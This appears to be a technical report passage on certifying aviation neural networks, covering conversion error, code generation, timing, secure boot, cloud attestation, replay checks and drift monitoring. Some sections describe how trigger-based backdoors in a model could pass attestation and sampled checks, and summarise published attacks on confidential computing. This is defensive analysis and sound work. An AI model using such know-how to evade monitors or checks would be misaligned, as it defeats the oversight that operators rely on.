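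This allowed the team to reuse the original test results, including an average error of 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. However, they had shown that the outputs were identical only for the 2,110 test inputs. Testing that many inputs would probably reveal a rounding difference, but it might miss a number that overflows only at extreme values. The team therefore used bound propagation, the technique that verifiers use, to show that every intermediate value fits its number format.

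Approximate replication allows a difference up to a set margin. If the installed model's output is never more than δ away from the original's, its average error can't be more than δ higher. In the 2025 study, an earlier version of the weight estimator had an average error of 0.053 on the scale that the team used, and the limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. The team repeated this calculation for eight measures of performance and kept the smallest margin, 0.008. They then compared the installed and original models on 4,288 samples:

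| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version did not have to match exactly, because its largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin. The three 16-bit formats use the same amount of memory, but one of them failed.

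### When tests are enough

A small difference matters most when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose a network gives "aircraft" a score of 0.51 and "empty sky" 0.49, and conversion can move each score by up to 0.015. The scores could become 0.495 and 0.505, which reverses the answer. Conversion can shrink the gap between two scores by up to twice the error, here 0.03, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same if the original gap is above 0.03, but not if it is 0.02, as in this example.

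The developers can use this to calculate the most accuracy that conversion could lose, without labelling any new images. If the top two scores are within 0.03 of each other for 60 of 10,000 test images, conversion can change at most 60 answers, so accuracy on that test set can fall by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. If the requirement is a rate, such as a timely warning for 95% of aircraft, a team can rerun the whole final test with the converted model on the real processor. This measures the version that will fly, so the team doesn't need to know how much its scores have changed. The rerun requires the complete labelled test set and enough time to run it on a slow processor.

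To reuse the original model's results, developers need a margin and evidence that the converted model stays within it. The largest difference found in a sample doesn't limit how large the difference could be on other inputs. If none of 4,288 independent samples exceeds the margin, the developers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.07% of similar inputs would (3 ÷ 4,288). In its guidance, EASA asks for this comparison on the test set, but Valot and colleagues doubt that the test set is always sufficient or even suitable. The test images were chosen to measure accuracy, while rounding errors may be largest on inputs that the test set rarely includes. Developers can use unlabelled or artificial inputs for the comparison, because the original model supplies the expected answer.

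If a property of the original model has been proved for every input in a region, the bound on the conversion error must also hold for every input in that region. The proof carries over to the converted model only if its margin is larger than that bound. Otherwise, the developers have to prove the property again for the converted model.

### Formats and code generators

Developers usually export models to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that most training programs support. An ONNX file stores the weights and the order of the operations, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) notes that the format still has no formal definition of what the operations mean. For example, ONNX does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number type. A signed 8-bit integer goes up to 127, so 127 + 1 could stay at 127 on one processor and become −128 on another.

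A working group is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, called SONNX, to close such gaps. The group includes Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, according to the software company Critical Software. As part of this work, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* provides formally verified versions of a few operations.

Valot and colleagues have two objections to SONNX, although Valot co-wrote a paper on it. They say it is a separate format that few machine-learning developers use, and they expect its strict definitions to rule out optimisations for particular processors, which would make the code slower. The first objection may become less important, because the working group says it wants to meet the needs of safety-critical industries without diverging from ONNX. The second is harder to avoid, because fixing the order of every addition prevents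 the use of a faster order.

A code generator then turns the exported model into an ordinary program. ACETONE, a free tool from researchers in Toulouse, writes C code with a fixed sequence of loops, which engineers can trace back to the layers of the network. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by the city's AI institute, ANITI, reports that the generated code's outputs differ from the training program's by about one millionth.

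Such tools still handle only some networks. In 2025, neither ACETONE nor a similar tool, onnx2c, supported the type of layer in the helicopter weight estimator, so the team rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a commercial modelling tool with a qualified code generator. In the later version, they also compared the Scade model with the ONNX file by inspection. Qualification covers the step from the Scade model to the code, so the team would have to find any mistake in the manual step through the inspection or the output comparison.

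AIDGE, an open-source platform under development in France, is meant to cover the whole path from training to installed code. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues want each layer to keep the same identity from the model to the source code, and each step to give the same result when repeated. According to the programme of DATE's 2026 workshop *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, AIDGE now includes ACETONE's approach and can test a network under simulated hardware faults. These features are useful, but an applicant would still have to show that the tool's output is correct for its own model.

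### Proving that the answer arrives in time

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late, so engineers calculate a *worst-case execution time*, the longest that a program could take on a given processor. They often do this with a tool that examines the code without running it. The way a generator writes the code can make a large difference to the result, as ANITI's figures show (in millions of processor cycles):

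| Code generator | ACAS Xu, measured | ACAS Xu, worst case | Small image network, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 0.5 | 6.1 | 166 |
| uTVM | 0.7 | 6.8 | 113 |
| Keras2C | 1.1 | 36.8 | 1,160 |

The measured and worst-case figures come from different chips, so they should only be compared within a column. Keras2C took about twice as long as ACETONE when measured, but its worst-case time was six times as long. Its code chooses each layer's routine indirectly, so the analysis tool has to assume the slowest possible choice every time. On a 100 MHz processor, an engineer would have to reserve 368 milliseconds for the Keras2C version and 61 milliseconds for the ACETONE version.

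Gauffriau and colleagues ran a network on an NVIDIA board with a graphics processor. Its outputs differed from PyTorch's by an average of one ten-millionth, but its running time ranged from 16 to 54 milliseconds over ten runs. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so the network would usually keep up but sometimes fall behind. The first layer took almost exactly the same time in every run, and the researchers could not explain the variation elsewhere in the network without knowing more about the chip.

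### Why graphics processors are hard to certify

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once, which suits image networks. Daedalean, the company that worked with EASA on a traffic-detection camera, needs 2 to 5 trillion operations a second for each camera. The ordinary processors that had evidence to support their use in aviation at the time were too slow for that.

In an appendix to the report by Cima and colleagues, Daedalean explains why it nevertheless avoids GPUs. It wrote the appendix in 2021, and EASA published it in January 2024. The main difficulties are these:

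- **Secret documentation.** Aviation guidance asks applicants to assess a chip's manual and its list of known faults. GPU makers treat much of this as a trade secret, and Daedalean could not get enough of it even after signing confidentiality agreements.
- **Hidden software.** One family of AMD chips contains about 650 kilobytes of built-in code that controls power and the scheduling of calculations. The user can't inspect it.
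- **Variation between chips.** Makers switch off faulty areas of a chip and sell the rest. Two chips sold as the same product can therefore have different timing.
- **Choices at run time.** Neural network software often tries several versions of a routine and keeps the fastest. Developers can fix the choice in advance, but people can hardly review the code that results.
- **Short product lives.** Makers support a design for a few years, while an aircraft may fly for decades.

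Daedalean had no reason to play down these problems, because it was defending its own choice of FPGAs, chips whose circuits the developer configures. It still considers the guidance on processors with many cores hard, rather than impossible, to meet. A GPU runs the same small program on many pieces of data, which makes its timing easier to model if there are few such programs.

Progress since then seems limited. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues still called the use of GPU code under DO-178C an open problem, and the 2026 DATE workshop listed the issues with such hardware as a discussion topic. The helicopter team avoided the problem because their network is small enough to run on ordinary avionics processors. An air navigation service provider that runs the arrival predictor on its own servers has an easier task, since the requirements are lower and it can replace a server every few years.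 It should still compare outputs whenever it changes a GPU or driver.

### Signed files and protected start-up

Once the converted model has passed its checks, the developers must ensure that the machine loads that file and no other. In the helicopter project, the weights are in a data file separate from the program, so the team can retrain the network without changing the code. The computer checks the weights' checksum when it powers on. A checksum is good at detecting accidental damage, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new one. Because the files are separate, an attacker can also replace the network's whole behaviour without touching the program. A digital signature should therefore cover the program, the weights and the settings together.

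On a server, the check must come before the computer loads the file. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can contain program code that runs during loading, so a malicious file could take control of the server before anyone checks the weights. Plain lists of numbers, as in the helicopter project, avoid this risk.

A signature check is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it. *Secure boot* protects that program with a chain of checks:

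1. The processor contains a public key, or its hash, that nobody can change after manufacture.
2. It uses this key to check the first start-up program.
3. That program checks the operating system, which checks the inference program and the model.
4. If any check fails, the machine refuses to start the model and reports the fault.

An attacker could still install an older version of the model, which has a valid signature and may have a known weakness. To prevent this, the signed file should include a version number, and the machine should store the highest number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. Staff then need a controlled way to return to an older version when an update causes problems.

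Access control limits who can attempt any of this. The person who trains a model does not need permission to install it, and the account that runs the predictor needs to read the weights but not change them.

### Wrong bits in memory

Even if a file is correct when it loads, its copy in memory can change afterwards. Cosmic radiation, which is stronger at cruising altitude, occasionally flips a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. An attacker who can run a program on the same server may be able to flip bits deliberately by reading nearby memory cells very rapidly.

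The effect depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its rough size and 23 for its digits. The small traffic camera has six weights, which take up 192 bits. Calculating the effect of each flip in turn shows that 33 of them would turn off the correct warning about the approaching aircraft, all among the 54 sign and size bits. A different flip would raise the first neuron's output weight from 0.54 to about 2 × 10³⁸, and the camera would then warn about every spot it saw.

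A large network can tolerate many small errors, but one enormous weight can still dominate its output. Integer formats limit the damage because a flipped bit can't take a weight outside the format's range. According to a talk at the DATE workshop, changing compiler settings or numerical precision also changes how often radiation makes a network fail on GPUs and FPGAs. A faster setting can fail more often and still produce more correct results over time, which is more useful in a data centre than in an aircraft that needs every warning.

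Error-correcting memory usually stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data. It repairs any single wrong bit in such a group and detects any two, so it would repair each of the camera's 192 possible errors. It may miss three or more wrong bits in one group, and it does not catch errors in the processor's calculations.

Repeated checks catch some of the rest. A network with 7 million 32-bit weights takes up 28 megabytes. If the computer processes ten images a second and checks one megabyte against its stored hash after each image, it covers the whole network every 2.8 seconds. It can also run the network on a stored image and compare the result with the known answer, which tests the processor as well as the memory. One image is not enough. For example, the speck of dirt leaves the camera's second neuron at zero, so a wrong output weight on that neuron would not change the answer.

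The draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE treats hardware failures as random. If one bit flips at random in the small camera, there is a 17% chance that it hides the aircraft. An attacker who can choose the bit needs to flip only one of the 33, so developers can't use the random failure rate to estimate the risk of an attack.

### An insider with both the file and its hash

Suppose one engineer at the air navigation service provider maintains both the arrival predictor's servers and the list of approved hashes. That engineer could install an altered model and add its hash to the list, and every later comparison would succeed. More frequent checks would not help, because each one would compare the model against the same false entry.

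The reference therefore has to be something the engineer can't change. If the developer signs the model and the provider's servers contain only the public key, the engineer can't produce a valid signature. An administrator might still replace the public key or the program that checks the signature, so secure boot stores the first key permanently in the chip. To guard against its own insiders, the developer can keep its secret key in a device that signs files without revealing the key, and require two people from different departments to approve each signature.

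A second signer should check the converted file independently, not just approve a hash from a colleague. They can repeat the conversion from the signed original model on a separate computer and compare the result with the file awaiting release. This works only if the conversion produces the same file every time, which is one practical reason for AIDGE's emphasis on repeatable steps. As with repeated training, the second computer should get its tools from a separate source.

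Keeping copies of each approved hash outside the organisation, for example with the aviation authority, makes it possible to detect later changes to the list. An inspector checking the installed file against these copies should not rely on the hash the server reports, because an administrator could make it display the expected value. Starting the machine from the inspector's own disk, or copying the file and calculating its hash on another computer, is safer. Both methods check only the stored file. The inspector also needs evidence that the server normally runs that file, which a hardware-signed report (remote attestation) can provide.

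## Checking a network that is trained or run in the cloud

An inspector can rarely start a cloud provider's machine from a separate disk. The checks that can replace an on-site visit depend on how much of the work the organisation has moved to the cloud.

### Three ways to use the cloud

The makers of the traffic camera might rent graphics processors for a few weeks of training, download the weights and install them in aircraft. The air navigation service provider might run its own arrival predictor on rented machines all year. Or it might send flight data to a supplier that returns predicted landing times and keeps its model secret.

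| | On premise | Trained in the cloud, installed elsewhere | Own model on rented machines | Supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Organisation | Organisation, with a copy in the cloud | Organisation, but live data pass through the cloud | Supplier holds the training data and receives the live data |
| Weights | Organisation | Organisation, after the download | Organisation, with a copy in the cloud | Supplier |
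| Software | Organisation | Shared during training | Shared: the cloud provider runs the lowest layers | Supplier |
| Hardware | Organisation | Cloud provider during training | Cloud provider | Supplier or its cloud provider |
| Checks that remain | All, including physical inspection | All tests and proofs on the downloaded model, repeated training | Tests and proofs on a copy, remote attestation, replayed inputs | Tests from outside, replayed inputs, the supplier's own evidence |

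Of the ways to use the cloud, training a network there limits checking the least, because the developers get the finished file back. They should keep the final test images out of the cloud, so that nobody there can adjust the training to suit those images. If repeating the whole training run costs too much, they can save the weights at 100 points during the run and repeat ten of the 100 stretches, chosen at random, on another computer. This sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one altered stretch if someone interfered with 20 of them, but only a 10% chance if someone interfered with one.

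On-premise operation lets the organisation choose when to update and keeps the predictor working when the internet connection fails. A large cloud provider usually has more security staff than an air navigation service provider and can move work to another site after a fire. The cloud also suits training, which needs many processors for a short time. Insiders are a risk in both arrangements, but in the cloud some of them work for another company.

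Aviation already uses public clouds, mostly for data and planning. The FAA distributes live flight and weather data through its SWIM Cloud Distribution Service, which runs on a public cloud. Lufthansa Group has worked with Google Cloud on software that suggests how to rearrange flights after a disruption, starting at its subsidiary SWISS. In 2020, EUROCONTROL's expert group wanted a shared AI infrastructure for European air traffic management, with easy access to computing power and a federated network of data stores. Uses like these don't keep aircraft apart, and people can fall back on older methods if the cloud returns a bad result or no result.

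### Remote attestation step by step

Ordinarily, a cloud provider's administrators can read and change everything in the memory of a rented machine. *Confidential computing* uses features of the processor to encrypt and isolate a customer's part of the memory, so that the provider's own software can't read or alter it. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.)

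The customer also needs to know that the protected machine is running the right software. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, provides evidence of this. For the arrival predictor, it could work like this:

1. **Preparation.** The air navigation service provider packs the operating system and the inference program into one image and calculates its expected *measurement*, a hash. It encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its own premises.
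2. **Measurement.** The rented machine starts the image in a protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes the software as it loads.
3. **Signed report.** The organisation sends a random number. The processor puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it. The random number prevents anyone from sending an old report again.
4. **Comparison.** A program on the organisation's premises checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. It compares the measurement with the expected one, and rejects processors whose built-in security software is out of date.
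5. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the organisation sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it.

A graphics processor has to supply a second report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of reports has passed the check.

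The weights arrive after the measurement, so the report covers them only indirectly. The measured program must reject any weights without the developer's signature. Otherwise, the report can show no fault even when the model has been altered.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. The next generation encrypts both.

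### What the protection costs

Two studies from 2026 measured the overhead for language models and got very different results. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, used a server with eight newer B200 processors.

| Hardware | Work | Loss of speed |
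|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Model with 7 billion weights | 15% less output, answers take 21% longer |
| One H100 | Model with 30 billion weights | 17% less output, answers take 27% longer |
| One B200, ordinary settings | Model with 8 billion weights | 35–39% |
| One B200, adjusted software | Model with 72 billion weights | Under 1% |
| Four or eight B200s, adjusted software | Model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% or 3% |
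| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report the loss of output as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. Dividing by the faster speed, as in the table, gives 15% and 17%. Their figures are the extra capacity a customer would need to make up the loss, and they suggest reserving 15–25% as a first estimate.

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the software. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to the graphics processor. In a synthetic test, one step of a language model took about 181 commands. The protected machine was 2.4 times slower than an unprotected one when the commands were sent one at a time, but only 4% slower when they were all recorded and sent as a package. Asad and Grunseid assume the hardware is secure and exclude attestation time from their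 figures.

The arrival predictor is much smaller than any of these models. If each prediction takes 50 commands, the protection adds about 0.6 milliseconds, which no controller would notice. But the added delay can be longer than average when a system is busy. With 32 requests running at once, the larger model on the protected H100 had reached its limit, and a typical request waited 20.8 seconds for its first word instead of 2.9. Capacity tests should therefore use the busiest hour's traffic.

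### Attacks on the protection

The protection is only as good as the chip, and several findings from 2025 and 2026 show how someone can defeat it.

The best-known attack, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, connected a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation, from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. They could then use the keys to sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work without protection.

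*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a second device, which makes a server keep using old data as if they were new. An attacker can install it in minutes, and on Intel's TDX it also allows false reports. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel's protection still does not cover physical attacks of the kind Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

These devices require someone to open the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious cloud host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge its reports. This is more worrying for a cloud customer, because an intruder who takes over the provider's management software could carry out the attack remotely.

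A customer can verify a genuine server but still send its data to a different machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The server's attestation report identifies the software but not where it runs. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the data from going to the wrong machine.

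*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Each processor's attestation evidence includes its unique identifier. The organisation that guards a data centre signs the identifiers of its own processors, and the customer rejects evidence from any others. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. It works even if an attacker has stolen a key from a processor elsewhere, because the manufacturer's certificates tie that key to that processor's identifier. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, each for its own chips.

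The remedy assumes that nobody hostile has physical access to the listed machines. Customers adopted confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the cloud provider, but the remedy requires them to trust its guards and technicians again. For the arrival predictor, attestation still offers useful protection against a remote intruder or an administrator without physical access, provided that the processors have no known weakness of the kind XCA found. It offers little protection against a malicious technician who can tamper with the hardware.

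### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report is evidence only of which software started, even if the report is genuine and the chip is sound. If the approved arrival predictor performs poorly in fog, it will perform just as poorly in a protected machine, and its signature will still be valid. A backdoor planted during training also passes attestation, because the expected measurement and signature were computed from the model after it was altered.

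The report also doesn't cover the data going into or coming out of the model. The protected machine can process a false flight plan just as it would a genuine one, and someone can change a landing time on its way to the controllers' screens. The inference program can make changes to an answer detectable by signing it together with a hash of the request, using a key that exists only inside the protected machine. An investigator can later use the signature to confirm which request produced which answer.

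When a supplier keeps its model secret, attestation can show the customer that the software hasn't changed since an earlier measurement. The customer can tell what the software is only if the customer or an independent assessor it trusts has examined the measured version.

### Replaying known inputs

Customers can also check the network's answers, with or without special hardware. An air navigation service provider, for example, can mix requests whose correct answers it already knows with live ones, and compare the cloud's answers with the known ones.

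Suppose someone in the cloud alters 1% of the answers at random. By the same calculation as for a test without failures, 300 checks all miss the alteration with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the organisation has about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. If it sends one check every five minutes, the time needed depends heavily on how often the answers are wrong:

| Share of answers altered | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time at one check every five minutes |
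|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 104 days |

The calculation assumes that nobody in the cloud can tell a check from a live request. If the organisation replays old traffic with its original dates, the attacker can recognise those requests, answer them honestly and alter the rest. The checks therefore need to contain current times and weather, arrive at irregular intervals and come from the same account as the live traffic. A trusted copy of the model on premise makes this easier, because it can calculate the right answer to a newly invented request.

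Even perfectly disguised checks will usually miss an alteration that takes effect only on a rare trigger. Suppose the altered predictor gives a wrong time for only one call sign out of 20,000. If 300 checks each use a different call sign, drawn at random from those 20,000, there is a 1.5% chance that one of them uses the trigger. If the trigger is a new call sign, such as one the attacker will file in a flight plan next month, the chance is zero.

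Checking live requests afterwards works better against triggers. Once the cloud has answered the day's real requests, the organisation picks 5% of them at random and runs them through its trusted copy, so an attacker can't know in advance which answers will be checked. If the trigger altered 20 answers that day, the chance of catching at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), but if it altered only one, the chance is 5%. The aircraft has probably landed by the time the check is run. Replaying requests can't reveal that someone copied the data or the weights, because copying doesn't change the answers.

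### When honest machines disagree

Comparing answers is difficult because two machines can do the same computation correctly and still give slightly different answers. As in repeated training, the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

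In a cloud, the order in which the machine adds numbers can change from one hour to the next, because the provider may move the work to a different model of graphics processor or process several requests together when traffic is heavy.

The organisation should therefore measure and set a tolerance before operation begins. It could run 10,000 requests on every type of machine the provider might use and record the largest difference from the trusted copy. If this is 0.02 seconds of landing time, and controllers don't care about errors below five seconds, a tolerance of 0.1 seconds leaves room for normal differences between machines. An attacker who knows the tolerance could move every landing time by 0.09 seconds without causing an alarm, but such a small change would do no harm.

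For a system that gives a yes-or-no answer, testers should compare the scores behind the answers, because the answer can differ between machines when the scores are nearly tied. Language models pose a similar problem, because one different word can change all the text after it. Testers should therefore give both machines the same preceding words and compare the probabilities they assign to the next word.

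A tight tolerance also causes false alarms. If machines that have not been tampered with exceed it once in 10,000 answers, a check every five minutes produces a false alarm about every 35 days. Repeating the request before anyone investigates will resolve some of these, as will a log of which type of machine gave each answer.

### A second provider or a cryptographic proof

Running the same model with two cloud providers and comparing every answer removes the need for sampling. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to alter both copies in the same way, including the same trigger. But if both copies come from the same altered file, they will give the same wrong answer, and the comparison will not reveal the tampering. Using two providers roughly doubles the cost of computing. That may be acceptable for a model as small as the arrival predictor, though the organisation could probably run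 the second copy of such a small model on its own premises.

A customer who can't copy a supplier's secret model can compare its predictions with those bought from a second supplier. The two models' predictions may differ by a minute or more even when both work properly, so this comparison finds only large errors.

*Proofs of inference* let users check an answer without rerunning the network or trusting the hardware. The operator publishes a *commitment* to the network's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash fixes a file. It then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights and the given input.

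Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an operator claims that A × B = C for the following matrices:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4)   B = (2, 0; 1, 3)   C = (4, 6; 10, 12)

The semicolon separates the two rows. To check the claim, the customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiplies B by them, which gives 2 and 16. Multiplying A by that result gives 34 and 70. Multiplying C directly by 1 and 5 also gives 34 and 70, so the claim passes. If the operator had written 7 instead of 6 in C, the first number from multiplying C would have been 39 instead of 34.

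Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion products, while this check takes three million. A false C is extremely unlikely to pass if the customer draws the numbers from a large range after the operator has committed to C. Proofs of inference combine many similar random checks, along with methods for checking the steps between the multiplications, into one short file.

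Producing the proof takes the most computation. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove the calculation of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems are probably faster, but 15 minutes is far too long for a traffic warning and awkward for a landing-time prediction. It would be acceptable for an investigation after an incident, or for a few predictions that an inspector picks at random each day. A network as small as the arrival predictor should need much less time.

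Proofs of inference normally use whole numbers, so the operator first has to convert the network and show that the conversion has not made it worse. Rounding then no longer depends on the machine, so the customer doesn't need to allow a tolerance when comparing results. Like attestation, a proof of inference shows little about the quality of the model.

### Updates that nobody announced

A supplier may replace its model without changing the web address, perhaps with a better model or a compressed one that costs less to run. The customer can detect this quickly by repeating a fixed set of test requests, because new weights usually change nearly every answer a little. To do this, the customer needs to keep the old answers and know how much answers from the same model vary between machines.

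Detecting the change is easier than judging whether it made the model worse. Suppose the old model predicted the landing times of 480 out of 500 stored flights to within two minutes of the known times, and the new model does so for 465. The new model gets 25 flights wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about one time in 60, so the new model is probably worse on flights like these.

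The customer can ask the supplier to keep each version available under a fixed name and to announce a replacement some weeks ahead. This gives the customer time to test the new version and get any approval it needs before the old one disappears. The customer can still use fixed test requests to check whether the supplier keeps its promise.

A cloud provider that only rents out machines can also change the system by updating a driver or replacing a graphics processor. An organisation that runs its own model can detect some of these changes from the attestation report. However, if the expected measurements haven't been updated in time, the predictor may fail to start after harmless maintenance.

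### Shared machines and outages

Other customers may be using the same physical server. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that causes memory errors in a workstation graphics card, despite its error-correcting memory, and uses them to take control of the whole computer. The H100 uses a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to it, but it weakens the assumption that error correction is enough to protect customers from each other. An organisation can keep other customers out by renting a whole server, but this costs more and does not keep out the provider's staff.

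Cloud providers often promise availability as a percentage. A promise of 99.9% still allows about 43 minutes without service in a 30-day month. If all 43 minutes fall in the morning rush, controllers will need another source of landing times, such as a simple calculation from distance and speed that runs on premise. A second cloud site helps against a power failure but less against a faulty update that the provider installs at both sites.

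With confidential computing, no protected machine can restart while the computer that checks the reports and releases the keys is down, even if the cloud itself is working. The organisation therefore needs a second such computer in another building.

At EASA's *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025), Lufthansa Cargo described how it plans for such losses. Its operations staff start from a hazard, list the systems and outside organisations involved, and decide how long each system may be unavailable and how recent the restored data must be. They give these limits to the information security team as requirements. For the arrival predictor, the longest acceptable outage might be ten minutes, which a promise of 99.9% availability a month would not guarantee.

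### What Part-IS requires of suppliers

Part-IS, the EU's information security rules for aviation, applies to aviation organisations, not to cloud companies in general. EASA explains that an organisation must manage the risks at its boundary with every supplier, whether or not the rules also apply to that supplier. The organisation can take its own measures, such as replay checks, or require measures from the supplier by contract. It remains accountable even if it hands over the work.

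The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), the part that covers air navigation service providers, sets several duties that affect a cloud contract:

- **Risk assessment (point 205).** The organisation identifies its connections with other organisations and the risks that come with them, and reviews the assessment when a connection changes.
- **Reporting (point 215).** A contracted organisation that may expose it to security risks affecting aviation safety must report security events to it, in the way the contract sets out.
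- **Oversight (point 235).** If the organisation contracts out part of its information security management, the contractor works under its oversight, and the aviation authority must be able to get access to the contractor on request.
- **Records (point 245).** It keeps those contracts for at least five years after they end or change.

EASA says that point 235 doesn't apply to every supplier, although people often read it as if it does. A company that only rents out servers would normally fall under point 205. If the company also monitors the predictor's logs for intruders on the organisation's behalf, that work is information security management and falls under point 235. The regulation applies directly to a supplier that is approved to design air traffic management systems.

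For everything else, the customer depends on the contract. Sassofia's *Information Security Management System* (2026), by a training company, interprets EASA's guidance as asking suppliers to report new or removed connections and configuration changes that could alter the risk, and to open their evidence or premises to audit. For a neural network, "configuration" should expressly include the weights, their numerical format, the inference software and the type of processor, because a cloud company might otherwise assume it need not report changes to them. A small air navigation service provider may have little power to negotiate with a global cloud company, but it can at least choose among standard offers by comparing them with the requirements in CEN's *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services* (2024).

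The contract should also set a deadline for the supplier to report incidents to the organisation. Under the regulation, the organisation must report a serious incident to its authority within 72 hours of learning about it. If the supplier waits three weeks to disclose an intrusion, the organisation can still meet that deadline, but the controllers will have kept using the predictor for those three weeks.

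## Monitoring in service and checking again after a change

The arrival predictor's test results lose value over time, even if nobody tampers with it, because they describe one model in the conditions of one period. Since the tests, airlines may have bought new aircraft types, and controllers may have started to space landing aircraft further apart. The traffic camera's lens collects scratches and its sensor loses pixels. Attackers get more time to study both systems, and every software update produces a version slightly different from the one that passed the tests.

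Engineers call such gradual changes *drift*. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a new aircraft type appears in the flight plans. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as with the wider spacing. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring as continuously checking a model's inputs and outputs for departures from the baseline set in training.

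The arrival predictor is easy to monitor because the true landing time is known within the hour. Suppose its error exceeded two minutes on 10% of flights at release, which is 50 flights on a day with 500 arrivals. Chance alone would push the daily count above 70 less than once a year, so 70 is a reasonable alarm limit. If the rate rises to 15%, the alarm will probably go off on the first day. A rise to 11% would trigger it only about once in two months, but would stand out in a month's total of 15,000 flights. Flights on the same day share the same weather, so the real limits have to be based on how much the count varies between actual days.

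No one reports afterwards which aircraft the camera missed. Its makers can compare its recordings with the positions that other aircraft broadcast, but this comparison leaves out gliders without transponders, which are the most important aircraft to detect.

### What a runtime monitor can watch

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a model in use and raises an alarm or hands over to a fallback.

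| What it watches | Example for the traffic camera | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Visibility and height of the sun, compared with the ODD | Dirt on the lens in fine weather |
| Unfamiliar input | Brightness of the image, compared with the training images | An ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Confidence | A score close to the warning threshold | A confident mistake |
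| Consistency over time | An aircraft that appears in one image and is gone in the next | A glider missed in every image |
| Agreement with another source | A radar echo where the camera reports empty sky | An aircraft that neither source detects |

Confidence takes the least extra computation to monitor, since the network already calculates a score, but it is often misleading. For example, ADIMA's classifier labelled motors as LEDs with high confidence.

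A consistency check can also forecast safety violations. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) tests such forecasts on a simulated taxiing aircraft. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A forecast gives the system time to slow down before the aircraft leaves the line. But the forecasting models are also trained networks, so they too need evidence that they work reliably.

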